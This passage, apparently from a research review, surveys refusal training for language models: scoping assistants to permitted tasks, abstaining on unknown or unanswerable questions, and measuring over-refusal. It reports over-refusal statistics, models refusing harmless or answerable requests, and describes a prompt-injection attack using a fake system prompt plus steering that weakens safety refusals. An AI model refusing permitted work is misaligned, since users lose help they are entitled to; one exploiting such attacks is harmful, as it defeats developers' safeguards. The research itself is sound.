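After SFT on six kinds of refusal example, the model refused 52% of requests of the same two unseen kinds, nearly twice the earlier rate. DPO and circuit breakers also improved considerably. The third view predicts this pattern, which is more striking because the system prompt alone did worse in this experiment, at 28%.

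But the permitted tasks changed too. Alpaca contains requests to write or summarise things, and a model permitted to write stories and summarise text could reasonably accept some of them. Part of the 72% that SFT answered in the first experiment may therefore have been permitted work. There is much less overlap when the only permitted tasks are programs and mathematics. We can't tell how much of the rise from 28% to 52% came from the wider variety of refusal examples and how much from the reduced overlap.

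In both experiments, the model with circuit breakers refused exactly as many permitted requests as the model with only the system prompt. This makes sense because circuit breakers are designed to leave the model's responses to permitted requests unchanged, including any mistaken refusals. SFT corrects these mistakes because it trains the model on the right answers.

### More kinds rather than more examples

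Yunis and colleagues also ran a more direct test on Mistral, IBM's Granite 7B and a Llama model from Meta. They kept sentiment analysis as the permitted task and added kinds of refusal example. The total number of refusal examples stayed at 2,048, so a model trained on 2,048 examples of one kind, or 512 each of four kinds. SFT did badly on unseen kinds when the refusal examples were all of one kind, and much better as they became more varied. Because the total stayed the same, more data can't explain the improvement.

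However, the models with more varied training were tested on fewer unseen kinds of request, because a kind no longer counts as unseen once it is added to the refusal examples. If the kinds removed from the test were harder to refuse than those that remained, the scores would have risen even without any benefit from variety. A cleaner experiment would score every model on the same unseen kinds, such as the five that these runs never used for training.

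Adding examples of the same kinds seems to matter much less. The researchers found that most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, or about 21 of each kind in the sentiment analysis experiment, which used six kinds of refusal example. SFT's scores on the permitted task barely changed as the number grew. With summarisation as the permitted task, SFT refused best with a middling number of examples, and the results for program execution were too noisy to interpret. For the dishwasher manufacturer, a couple of dozen examples each of many kinds of off-task request would probably help more than two thousand requests for poems.

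Variety didn't help every method. Circuit breakers were the strongest choice when refusal examples were all alike, but for sentiment analysis they got worse as more kinds were added. Yunis and colleagues suspect that it is hard for the model to find a new direction for the activations of so many different requests at once. The method was also hard to tune because a small change in the number of training steps could change the result a lot. The researchers recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless varied refusal examples are hard to get.

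The refusal examples also need to include requests close to the permitted task. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the model to do a single task, such as summarising news, and refuse all other summarisation. When the training set included other summarisation tasks as refusal examples, DPO, circuit breakers and the probe all did well. When it included only six kinds of more distant request, circuit breakers and the probe still did well, but SFT and DPO did poorly on the other kinds of summary.

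Permitted requests matter as well. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which concerns refusals of harmful requests, includes a model fine-tuned on about 700 refusal examples and no permitted requests. The model then refused far more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. That training did not teach it to distinguish between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, however varied the refusal examples might have been.

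*Refuse without Refusal* (2026), also about harmful requests, varied the refusals rather than the requests. It replaced one stock refusal with 15 phrasings in different tones, and the models then refused fewer harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. They did better still when the training examples kept the explanation but dropped the refusal statement. The stock sentence in Yunis and colleagues' training data might therefore have caused some refusals of permitted requests, although SFT produced so few of these that changing the sentence could have helped only a little.

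### Changes near the end of the prompt

Yunis and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after training with each method, for every prompt token at every layer. SFT and DPO made only small changes, in the deeper layers and near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed the activations throughout.

After SFT, the model appears to process most of the request as it did before, and to process it differently only just before it replies. This comparison can't show whether the model has learned to act on a representation of the task type that it already had or to respond to cues in the request's wording, because it could use either at that point.

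Yunis, Huo and colleagues suggest that the wider changes made by circuit breakers help them withstand attacks. The first version of their study, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers* (2024), includes an attack in which the user's message opens with a false system prompt that names the off-task request as the permitted task. They tested this attack on models trained with summarisation as the permitted task and six kinds of refusal example.

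The fine-tuned Granite model refused at least 98.8% of every kind of off-task request, including the three kinds it had never seen. The fine-tuned Mistral model trained on the same refusal examples but refused at most 5.1% of any kind, even the kinds it had trained on. Before training, Mistral had refused between 3% and 65% under this attack, depending on the kind, so supervised fine-tuning had made it more vulnerable. Circuit breakers raised Mistral's refusal rate to 100% for all nine kinds.

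The variety of requests does not easily explain this, because it was the same for both models. Mistral may have learned to rely on the system prompt to identify the permitted task, which would explain why a second prompt easily misled it. Every training example began with the same system prompt, so nothing in the training discouraged this reliance.

When an earlier turn of the conversation contained an off-task request of the same kind with an answer, Granite refused only 3.5% of the maths problems and 14.1% of the Alpaca requests, though it still refused 90.6% of the question-answering requests. None of its refusal examples followed such a conversation. CantTalkAboutThis trains on whole conversations and covers more of these cases.

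If coverage decides the result, the training examples need to vary in their system prompts and surrounding conversations as well as in their requests. A developer who collected hundreds of kinds of off-task request but put them all in the same template would have varied only the requests.

The difference between Granite and Mistral may also explain why the study's conclusions changed. The 2024 version based its main results on Mistral and called SFT "quite poor" at refusing irrelevant requests. The version published in 2026 covers all three model families and says SFT gives the best results when the refusal examples are diverse.

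### Newer models and smaller training sets

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. Yunis and colleagues compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that results improved with size, so a much larger model may need less variety to reach the same refusal rate. It may also need less training of any kind, because it follows its system prompt better.

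*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) gives some idea of the progress in prompting. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant, Claude caught 85.6% of the off-task queries with a prompt that listed the permitted purposes. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, caught 58.1%. But judging by the reported F1 scores, about 16% of the queries Claude flagged were permitted, compared with about 2% for RoBERTa. Claude therefore refused more permitted queries, and a developer could probably have narrowed the gap by lowering RoBERTa's threshold for flagging a query.

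This means the 28% and 42% rates for the system prompt alone are a poor guide to what a current large model would do with the same instruction. The scoping study is still relevant, though, because many developers use small open models for cost or privacy.

How the study counts refusals is a smaller problem. Searching for words such as "sorry" at the start of a reply works well when a model has learned one fixed refusal sentence. But a line of dialogue can also begin "Sorry, I'm late", which may be why the fine-tuned Mistral model scored 5.1% for dialogue writing under the false system prompt when most other kinds scored zero. For circuit breakers, the study identifies refusals by repetition, so their refusal rates measure how often the model fails to give a usable answer, and the user may not learn why it failed.

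A newer study, *Steering to Say No* (2026), suggests that small training sets can be less reliable than the figure of 128 examples implies. It fine-tuned models that take both images and text on 200 examples to refuse questions outside a given scope. The refusal rate on out-of-scope questions ranged from 8% to 88.5% with mathematics as the subject, and from 90.5% to 98% with art theory.

The paper attributes the unreliable results to the small amount of data. That may be right, but both subjects had the same amount, so something else must explain the difference between them. The proposed alternative, which adds a vector to the model's activations to steer it towards refusing, beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 settings. However, the comparison used only refusal rates, which a method can raise by making the model refuse more of everything.

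*SCOPE* (2026) describes a method, related to the probe, that doesn't require retraining the model. It reads the model's hidden layers and rejects unsupported requests before the model writes a reply. The paper found that different kinds of boundary, such as a new purpose or unfamiliar wording of a supported one, produce different patterns in those layers.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) builds a gate from permitted requests alone, so the variety of refusal examples can't limit it. But the gate has to treat any request that looks unlike the permitted ones as off-task, and the paper warns that it may wrongly reject some groups of users or topics more than others. For example, it could reject a customer's valid question about her dishwasher because she phrased it in a way that the manufacturer's examples didn't include. The result would then depend on the variety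 of the permitted requests.

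## Whether the model holds an internal signal that refusal can use

A gate that reads a model's activations can reject a request only if that request produces activations that differ from those of permitted requests. Similarly, refusal training can extend refusals from the training examples to unseen requests only if both share some internal feature that is absent from requests the model should answer.

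The three views differ over what that feature is. On the skill view, it is a general signal that a question can't be answered. On the cue view, it is incidental, like the missing greeting. If variety decides the result, there may be several narrower signals, and each kind of refusal example connects one of them to the words "I don't know".

Activations contain a lot of information that never affects the model's reply, so a researcher who can read such a signal from them still needs separate evidence that the model uses it when it replies. A developer also needs fine-tuning to strengthen that use, and whether it does so has to be tested separately.

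### Two kinds of made-up answer

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that refusal training works much better for one type of false answer about a person than for another. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name and the city often appear together in its training text. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned nothing about the person. It may say, for example, that someone called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

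They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. It got 3,506 right. To sort the wrong answers, they ran the prompts again while blocking the model's attention to the person's name. (Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones.) If an answer depends on what the model associates with the name, blocking should change the probabilities of the next word considerably. The researchers measured this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q the new set and M their average, it is

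JS = ½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)], summed over the possible next words w

which is zero when blocking changes nothing. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. That gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. Some correct answers must also fall below their own average, so the unassociated group probably includes some answers that did draw on the name.

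Inside the model, associated hallucinations looked like correct answers. The researchers compared activations at the last word of the prompt by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the early layers, the similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. The researchers think this is because the model adds information about each person in the middle layers, and has little to add about unfamiliar people. A probe distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated ones.

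They then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 of the questions it had answered with unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those it had answered with unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those with associated ones, which was no more than the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. On the study's full mix of questions, these rates would raise the accuracy of the model's answers from 29% to 51%, but the share of its mistakes that are associated hallucinations would rise from 16% to 43%.

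When the researchers trained the model to refuse associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones. This is a problem for the view that variety decides the result, because the training set had a thousand examples of the same kind as the test. More coverage seems to help only if the examples share something in the model's internal representations. Training was only one pass through 2,000 examples, so a longer run might do better, but the probe's score suggests the model has little internal signal for it to use.

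The 82% may also depend on how well known a person is, which is a simpler signal than the model's knowledge. Monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, nearly as good as the probe's. The model may have learned to decline questions about obscure people, a sensible rule that fails when the model knows a lot about someone but not his mother's name.

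*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce this failure. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) summarise it in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*: the model refuses by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal. When they suppress it wrongly, the model makes up an answer. The dishwasher assistant could fail this way if a well-known company makes the manufacturer's motors. The model might name that company when asked who supplied the pump, and refusal training would be unlikely to stop it.

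When Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, agreement among the answers detected unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.84, but associated ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. R-Tuning's entropy variant relies on this kind of agreement, so it would probably miss many associated hallucinations. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs, and its method could miss them too if those beliefs mostly reflect how strongly the model recalls something.

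### A direction for unanswerable questions

When a question comes with a passage, whether it is answerable depends on the passage rather than the model's memory. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction in the activations that marks questions the passage doesn't answer. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions (real users' questions) and MuSiQue (questions that need facts from several paragraphs). They prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage didn't contain the answer.

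At each layer, and at several positions just before the reply, the researchers average the activations h over the unanswerable questions and over the answerable ones, then subtract:

v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable)

This gives many candidate directions. They add each one to the model's activations on a separate set of questions and keep the one that most increases the log-odds of the first token of "unanswerable". The score for a new question is

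s = h · v / ‖v‖

which measures how far its activations extend along the chosen direction. If the score is above a threshold, the question counts as unanswerable.

The researchers compared this direction with a logistic regression classifier trained on activations. On new questions from the dataset used to build both, the classifier recognised about 87% of unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On the other datasets, the classifier's rate fell by 30.2% on average and the direction's by 7.4%. One likely reason is that logistic regression can use any quirk that separates the two classes in its training set, while the direction is a difference between averages and so is less flexible.

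These figures cover only unanswerable questions. The share of answerable questions correctly classified using the direction fell by about 12 percentage points on average across the study's full results. The table shows how much the choice of threshold affected the results in three of the tests on Llama. The first figure in each cell uses the threshold from the original dataset, and the second uses one reset on labelled questions from the new dataset.

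| Direction from | Tested on | Answerable recognised | Unanswerable recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 16.4% → 77.2% | 97.9% → 76.7% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 99.6% → 87.0% | 18.5% → 78.1% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 28.2% → 29.3% | 96.0% → 95.8% |

With their original thresholds, the SQuAD 2.0 direction labelled nearly everything in MuSiQue unanswerable, and the MuSiQue direction labelled nearly everything in SQuAD 2.0 answerable. Both directions ranked the new questions fairly well, but the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old thresholds were in the wrong place. Resetting the thresholds fixed both cases, though it made almost no difference to the direction from Natural Questions.

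A fine-tuned model could fail in the same way if it refuses whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold. On a new dataset, it might refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing even though the signal is still there. This may be what happened to the model that almost stopped refusing SQuAD 2.0 questions after RL on TimeQA. A developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of question to correct the threshold, and there are none for a kind that nobody anticipated.

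The direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 14 of 24 comparisons across datasets, and better in 21 when Lavi and colleagues reset its threshold. They didn't reset the classifier's threshold, so resetting may account for part of the advantage in those 21.

They also tried the directions on questions without passages. With reset thresholds, F1 scores were 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE, a set of forum questions, some of which have false premises. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions differ in style, which may explain some of its result. The lower scores on CREPE suggest that a signal for missing information is only partly a signal for a false premise.

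### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

If all refusals drew on the same signal, training a model to refuse for one reason should help it refuse for others. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, the user asks how to find the phone number of a character in a novel, a resident in the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, and the building's management office. A model should refuse to find the character's number because it doesn't exist and the resident's because it is private, but it should help with the other two. Most of the knowledge-based refusals concern invented or unverifiable things, so the study provides less evidence about real facts that a model never learned.

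Ordinary chat models learn these two kinds of refusal at different stages of training, often from undisclosed data. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers themselves fine-tuned three models on both kinds. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The table shows the results for each order of training. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, and the last column gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

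| Model and training order | GSM8K correct | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 65.5% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 49.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 62.6% | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 35.3% |
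| Knowledge, then safety | 70.1% | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% | 18.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 60.2% | 41.1% | 15.3% | 43.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 47.6% | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 51.8% | 67.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 45.3% | 43.6% | 11.5% | 44.9% | 84.2% |

All three models did much better when knowledge training came first. With safety training first, they refused most harmless requests and gave fewer correct answers. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training broadly suppressed the models' replies before knowledge training could make refusals more selective. For Llama and Qwen, a simpler explanation is that the last stage of training had the most influence. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests to 59.6%, and safety training alone lowered them to 12.4%. Gemma doesn't fit this pattern,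 because either kind of training alone reduced its refusals.

The researchers then examined the activations of the original models and the versions given knowledge training first. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for a matched harmless or answerable question from those for the question that called for refusal, then averaged the differences. The resulting directions for knowledge and safety had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that a common direction, halfway between the two, accounts for 0.92 to 0.95 of each one's length. This figure adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because for two directions with cosine c it always equals √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when the directions are at right angles.

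Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around. A probe trained on safety refusals and their controls was right about 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge questions, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to each reason appeared mainly in the last layers. The researchers also translated the final activations into words. The part common to both kinds of refusal corresponded to "sorry" and "regret", and the part that differed corresponded to words such as "presently" for knowledge and "legal" and "privacy" for safety. They conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

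But the set contains only questions that all six models handled correctly, refusing the two they should refuse and answering the other two. So the shared direction may mostly reflect that the model is about to refuse, whatever the reason. Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguous questions and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguous questions and safety.

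They didn't select questions by whether the model refused them, and their main experiments let it reason before replying, so the activations they measured didn't come immediately before a refusal. They also used different kinds of questions for each reason, which could have lowered the overlap. If the first two differences explain the gap, then refusals share mostly the act of refusing, and the model recognises each reason largely separately. Training on one reason would then make it easier for the model to refuse for the others without teaching it when those refusals are appropriate.

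### Reading the signal and using it

A simple equation helps to separate the three claims. Let s be the strength of the signal for a question, and suppose that

log-odds of refusing = k + gs

A researcher can read the signal if s is usually higher for questions the model should refuse. The model uses the signal if g is above zero, and fine-tuning strengthens that use if it raises g. But fine-tuning could also raise k, which would make the model more likely to refuse any question.

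There is good evidence that researchers can read a signal for questions that a passage doesn't answer and for questions about unfamiliar people. However, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites an argument by Hewitt and Liang (2019) that an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model already represents the property. Surface features may also account for much of a probe's accuracy. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe that predicted which instruction a model would follow scored 0.97, but surface features alone would have scored 0.80. The earlier comparison of kept and deleted passages had the same problem on RepLiQA, where counting words worked better than the probes.

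Researchers test whether the model uses the signal by changing it and observing the replies. When Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the activations at the highest strength they tried, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it, the rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. This is good evidence that g is above zero, although some effect was likely because the researchers had chosen the direction for its ability to make the model say "unanswerable".

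Adding the same amount to s for every question is equivalent to raising k, so it can't show how much the model normally relies on the signal to choose between questions. A better test would give every question the same value of s and check whether the model could still choose which ones to refuse. Some evidence suggests that models leave part of the signal unused, since Lavi and colleagues could use their direction to detect more unanswerable questions than the models declined when prompted to decline them.

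Itai and colleagues got similar results for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety. For all three, adding a direction could increase needless refusals, and subtracting one could reduce correct refusals. They asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton in a film that has no such character. At first it reasoned that it didn't recall the name and expressed uncertainty. With the safety direction subtracted, it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. Weakening refusals for safety can therefore also weaken refusals for missing knowledge. Directions from closely matched questions had larger effects than directions from unrelated datasets, which suggests that near-miss examples also help researchers isolate the signal.

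There is less evidence that fine-tuning makes a model use the signal more, and the best of it comes from Cheang and colleagues. They found that refusals transferred well for unassociated hallucinations, which were easy to distinguish inside the model before refusal training, but poorly for associated ones, which were not. We would expect this if training raises g, but other differences between the two kinds of hallucination could also explain it.

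Son and colleagues' results are also compatible with this claim. After knowledge and safety training, a probe's accuracy on knowledge refusals changed by less than two percentage points in each model, while the models' replies changed a lot. Training may have taught the models to act on a signal they already had. But the original models had already learned some refusals, and the test used only questions that every model handled correctly, so the signal had little room to become clearer.

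Fine-tuning can also work mainly by making a model more reluctant to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, includes a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, while models without such training attempted at least 78.7%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for the original model. We would expect a larger gain in accuracy if training had mainly improved the model's use of a signal for what it could answer.

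### A signal for off-task requests

Off-task requests are harder to detect this way because a request is off-task only in relation to the assistant's job. An internal signal that a request is for a poem would help the dishwasher manufacturer, but it wouldn't indicate that the request is outside the assistant's job.

The probe in the scoping study by Yunis and colleagues refused most unseen kinds of off-task request, but the system prompt stayed the same throughout each experiment, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the type of request without comparing it with the assigned task. The gate in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* also relies on the type of request. It was much worse at rejecting requests that resembled the permitted ones in style and differed only in meaning. On CLINC150, it couldn't reliably separate permitted purposes from the others. The paper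 attributes this to internal features too coarse to distinguish such similar purposes, though a probe trained on both permitted and unpermitted requests might find differences that this gate missed.

None of these studies isolates a signal for "outside my assigned task". To look for one, a researcher could pair the same request with two system prompts, one that permits it and one that doesn't, and compute a direction from the difference. The direction would have to work for new requests and jobs, including jobs whose system prompts state the assistant's purpose without listing what it should refuse. Off-task refusals might resemble safety refusals more than admissions of ignorance, because the model could answer off-task and unsafe requests but shouldn't. Neither Son and colleagues nor Itai and colleagues included off-task requests, so their comparisons don't test this.

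## Whether more refusals mean better judgement about when to refuse

Training can make a model refuse far more often without making it any better at choosing what to refuse. If the log-odds of refusing are k + gs, where k is the model's general readiness to refuse and g is its reliance on an internal signal s, training may raise k rather than g. Suppose s is 1 for every unanswerable question and −1 for every answerable one, and the model starts with k = −2 and g = 1. It then refuses 27% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. Raising g to 4 makes it refuse 88% of unanswerable questions and almost no answerable ones. Raising k to 1 instead makes it refuse the same 88% of unanswerable questions, but also 50% of answerable ones.

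A test that contains only unanswerable questions gives the same score to a model that refuses only those questions and a model that refuses everything. Many of the most impressive results come from such tests, including R-Tuning's refusal rates and the 94% score on SelfAware after training on unsolvable mathematics problems.

Refusal rates on unanswerable questions may be a poor measure of a model's judgement. *Purging the Gray Zone* applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, using questions from TriviaQA. The Llama model then refused 98.1% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware and 91.8% of those in FalseQA, while the Qwen model refused 82.6% and 67.5%. But the two were almost level on ordinary factual questions, where a model loses points for refusing what it knows. Their combined scores for answering and refusing (An and Xu's harmonic mean, here out of 100) were 74.4 for Llama and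 75.0 for Qwen on TriviaQA, and 58.7 for both on Natural Questions. The Llama model may be better at recognising unanswerable questions, or it may refuse more of anything that looks odd. To find out, we would need to test both models on answerable questions that look just as odd.

### A measure that ignores how often a model refuses

Reporting the over-refusal rate as well helps a lot, but it doesn't always show which model has better judgement. If one model refuses 60% of the questions it should and 10% of those it shouldn't, and another refuses 80% and 25%, the second could have worse judgement or could just be more cautious.

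Pan and colleagues propose the Refusal Index to distinguish refusing more often from judging better when to refuse. It is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it would get it wrong. A rank correlation compares only the order of the questions, so the index is 1 if both probabilities put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

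A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so the researchers run the test twice. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they take away the option to refuse and repeat the questions it refused, to see which it would have got right. They then assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance to answer and one for difficulty, and that the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses when the first score passes one threshold and makes a mistake when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates determine the thresholds. The researchers choose the ρ that best fits the counts from the two passes, and convert it:

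Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

A hypothetical model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It refuses 50 questions, 40 of which it would have got wrong. With the error rate and the refusal rate both at one half, ρ = sin(2π(0.40 − 0.25)) = 0.81, so the index is about 0.80. A second version of the model refuses only 20 questions, about 19 of which it would have got wrong. Its index is also about 0.80, although it refuses 38% of the questions it would get wrong, compared with 80% for the first version, and 2% of those it would get right, compared with 20%. A model that refused questions at random would have an index of zero at any refusal rate.

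Pan and colleagues checked this stability by giving five models system prompts that asked for more or less caution. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the refusal rate changed by an average of 0.98 between the most and least cautious runs, as a normalised difference. The F-score that SimpleQA normally uses changed by −0.54, and the index by only 0.07. The index's average understates how much it changed in individual models, because increases in some cancelled decreases in others. For Gemma 3 12B, it changed by 0.42. Ignoring the signs, the index changed by an average of 0.18, still about a third of the F-score's change.

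The index doesn't show whether a model refuses the right number of questions. A model could rank the questions perfectly and still refuse nearly all of them, so a developer also needs the two refusal rates. The method also requires every question to have a correct answer, which restricts it to unknown questions. It can't score a refusal to name a part for a missing error code, or to write a wedding poem.

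### Why refusal training overshoots

Refusal-aware instruction tuning trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong, but it often makes the model also refuse questions it had got right. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which this tuning cut correct answers on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. They attribute the problem to two conflicts in the training data.

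The first, called static conflict, occurs when two questions look almost the same to the model but have opposite training targets. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 on one multiple-choice question and 0.49 on a similar one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first question keeps its answer as the target, while the second question's target becomes "I don't know". If the model can't tell ten such questions apart, and eight have refusals as targets, the training loss is lowest when it refuses each with a probability of 0.8. A model that always gives its most probable reply will then refuse all ten, including the two it should answer.

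Eight refusals in every ten training examples is a realistic share, because Zhu and colleagues used four refusal examples for every answered question in all their refusal training. They don't list this ratio as a cause of over-refusal, but it determines whether the model tends to answer or refuse when it can't tell which questions it should refuse. *Purging the Gray Zone* varied the share of answered questions while keeping the training set at 20,000 questions. As that share grew, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

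Zhu and colleagues looked for static conflict by comparing the activations for each refusal example with those for every answered example. They counted a conflict if the closest pair had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and found many. They argue that correctness is a poor way to sort similar questions because a tiny change in the activations can abruptly change whether an answer is correct. The probability of an answer changes smoothly, and the jump comes from imposing a cut-off. But questions near the cut-off will still get opposite labels despite differing very little.

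The second problem, dynamic conflict, arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. For example, the model might get a question right in three of ten attempts before training, so the target answer is set to "I don't know". Training on other questions then brings out knowledge it couldn't reliably express, and halfway through it would get the question right seven times in ten. The target answer is still "I don't know", so the model is learning to decline a question it can usually answer.

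Zhu and colleagues estimated how often this happens by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly. The model initially gave the correct option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 of the 14,042 MMLU exam questions, and that probability rose for 69% of the 5,175 after the fine-tuning. Even a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 counts, though, so the share that became answerable may be much smaller. On TriviaQA, where each question's score is the share of ten attempts that are correct, only 12% of the low-scoring questions improved after similar training.

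Their remedy, CRaFT, removes both kinds of conflict from the training set:

1. The original model answers every question, and the researchers record how often it is correct and how certain it is. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is Σ p log p over the four options, which is 0 when the model is sure of one and −1.39 when it finds all four equally likely. For open questions, it is the average similarity in meaning between ten answers.
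2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions it already answers correctly, then test it again. They call this rehearsal training.
3. They drop questions that scored below the cut-off but improved in the rehearsal, because the model may learn to answer them anyway.
4. From the questions above the cut-off, they keep the ones with the most certain answers. From the remaining questions below it, they keep the least certain and change their targets to "I don't know". They then fine-tune the original model on this smaller set.

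Because of the last step, the model is seldom trained to refuse questions that it answers confidently but wrongly. Users are least likely to notice these mistakes.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Each cell shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused, with the refusals calculated by subtraction. The researchers trained the model on MMLU before testing it on MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and on TriviaQA before testing it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

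| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0 | 80.6 / 19.5 / 0 | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 |
| Standard refusal tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 |
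| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

Although Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, it refused more than standard tuning on three of the four sets. On MMLU, it gave 10.6 fewer correct answers and 12.0 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than standard tuning. Comparing CRaFT with the prompt gives better evidence of judgement, because the two refused similar shares of MMLU questions. CRaFT gave more correct answers than the prompt and just over half as many wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, it again gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the prompt, while refusing less.

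The results on Natural Questions are very different. CRaFT refused more than half the questions, but was right on only 40.9% of those it answered, compared with 40.3% for the original model on the whole set. Refusing at random would have done about as well, and the simple prompt, at 44.6%, did better. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge as well as its choice of refusals. A version trained on TriviaQA with ordinary answers was right on 30% of the Natural Questions it attempted.

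Zhu and colleagues combine these outcomes in what they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. If the original model answers a share c₀ correctly and w₀ wrongly, and the trained model c and w, the score is

c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

Random refusals score zero because they leave the ratio of correct to wrong answers unchanged. For Llama 3 8B, CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 to 34.0 on MMLU, but only from −0.1 to 0.4 on Natural Questions, where the prompt scored 5.0. Each wrong answer cancels out about two correct ones on MMLU but only two-thirds of one on Natural Questions, because the formula weights mistakes by the original model's accuracy rather than by the harm they do.

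The older Llama 2 7B improved much less over standard tuning on MMLU (from 11.3 to 12.5) and ARC-Challenge, but slightly more on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On ARC-Challenge, it scored slightly higher with certainty alone or rehearsal alone than with both.

### Refusing with documents in the prompt

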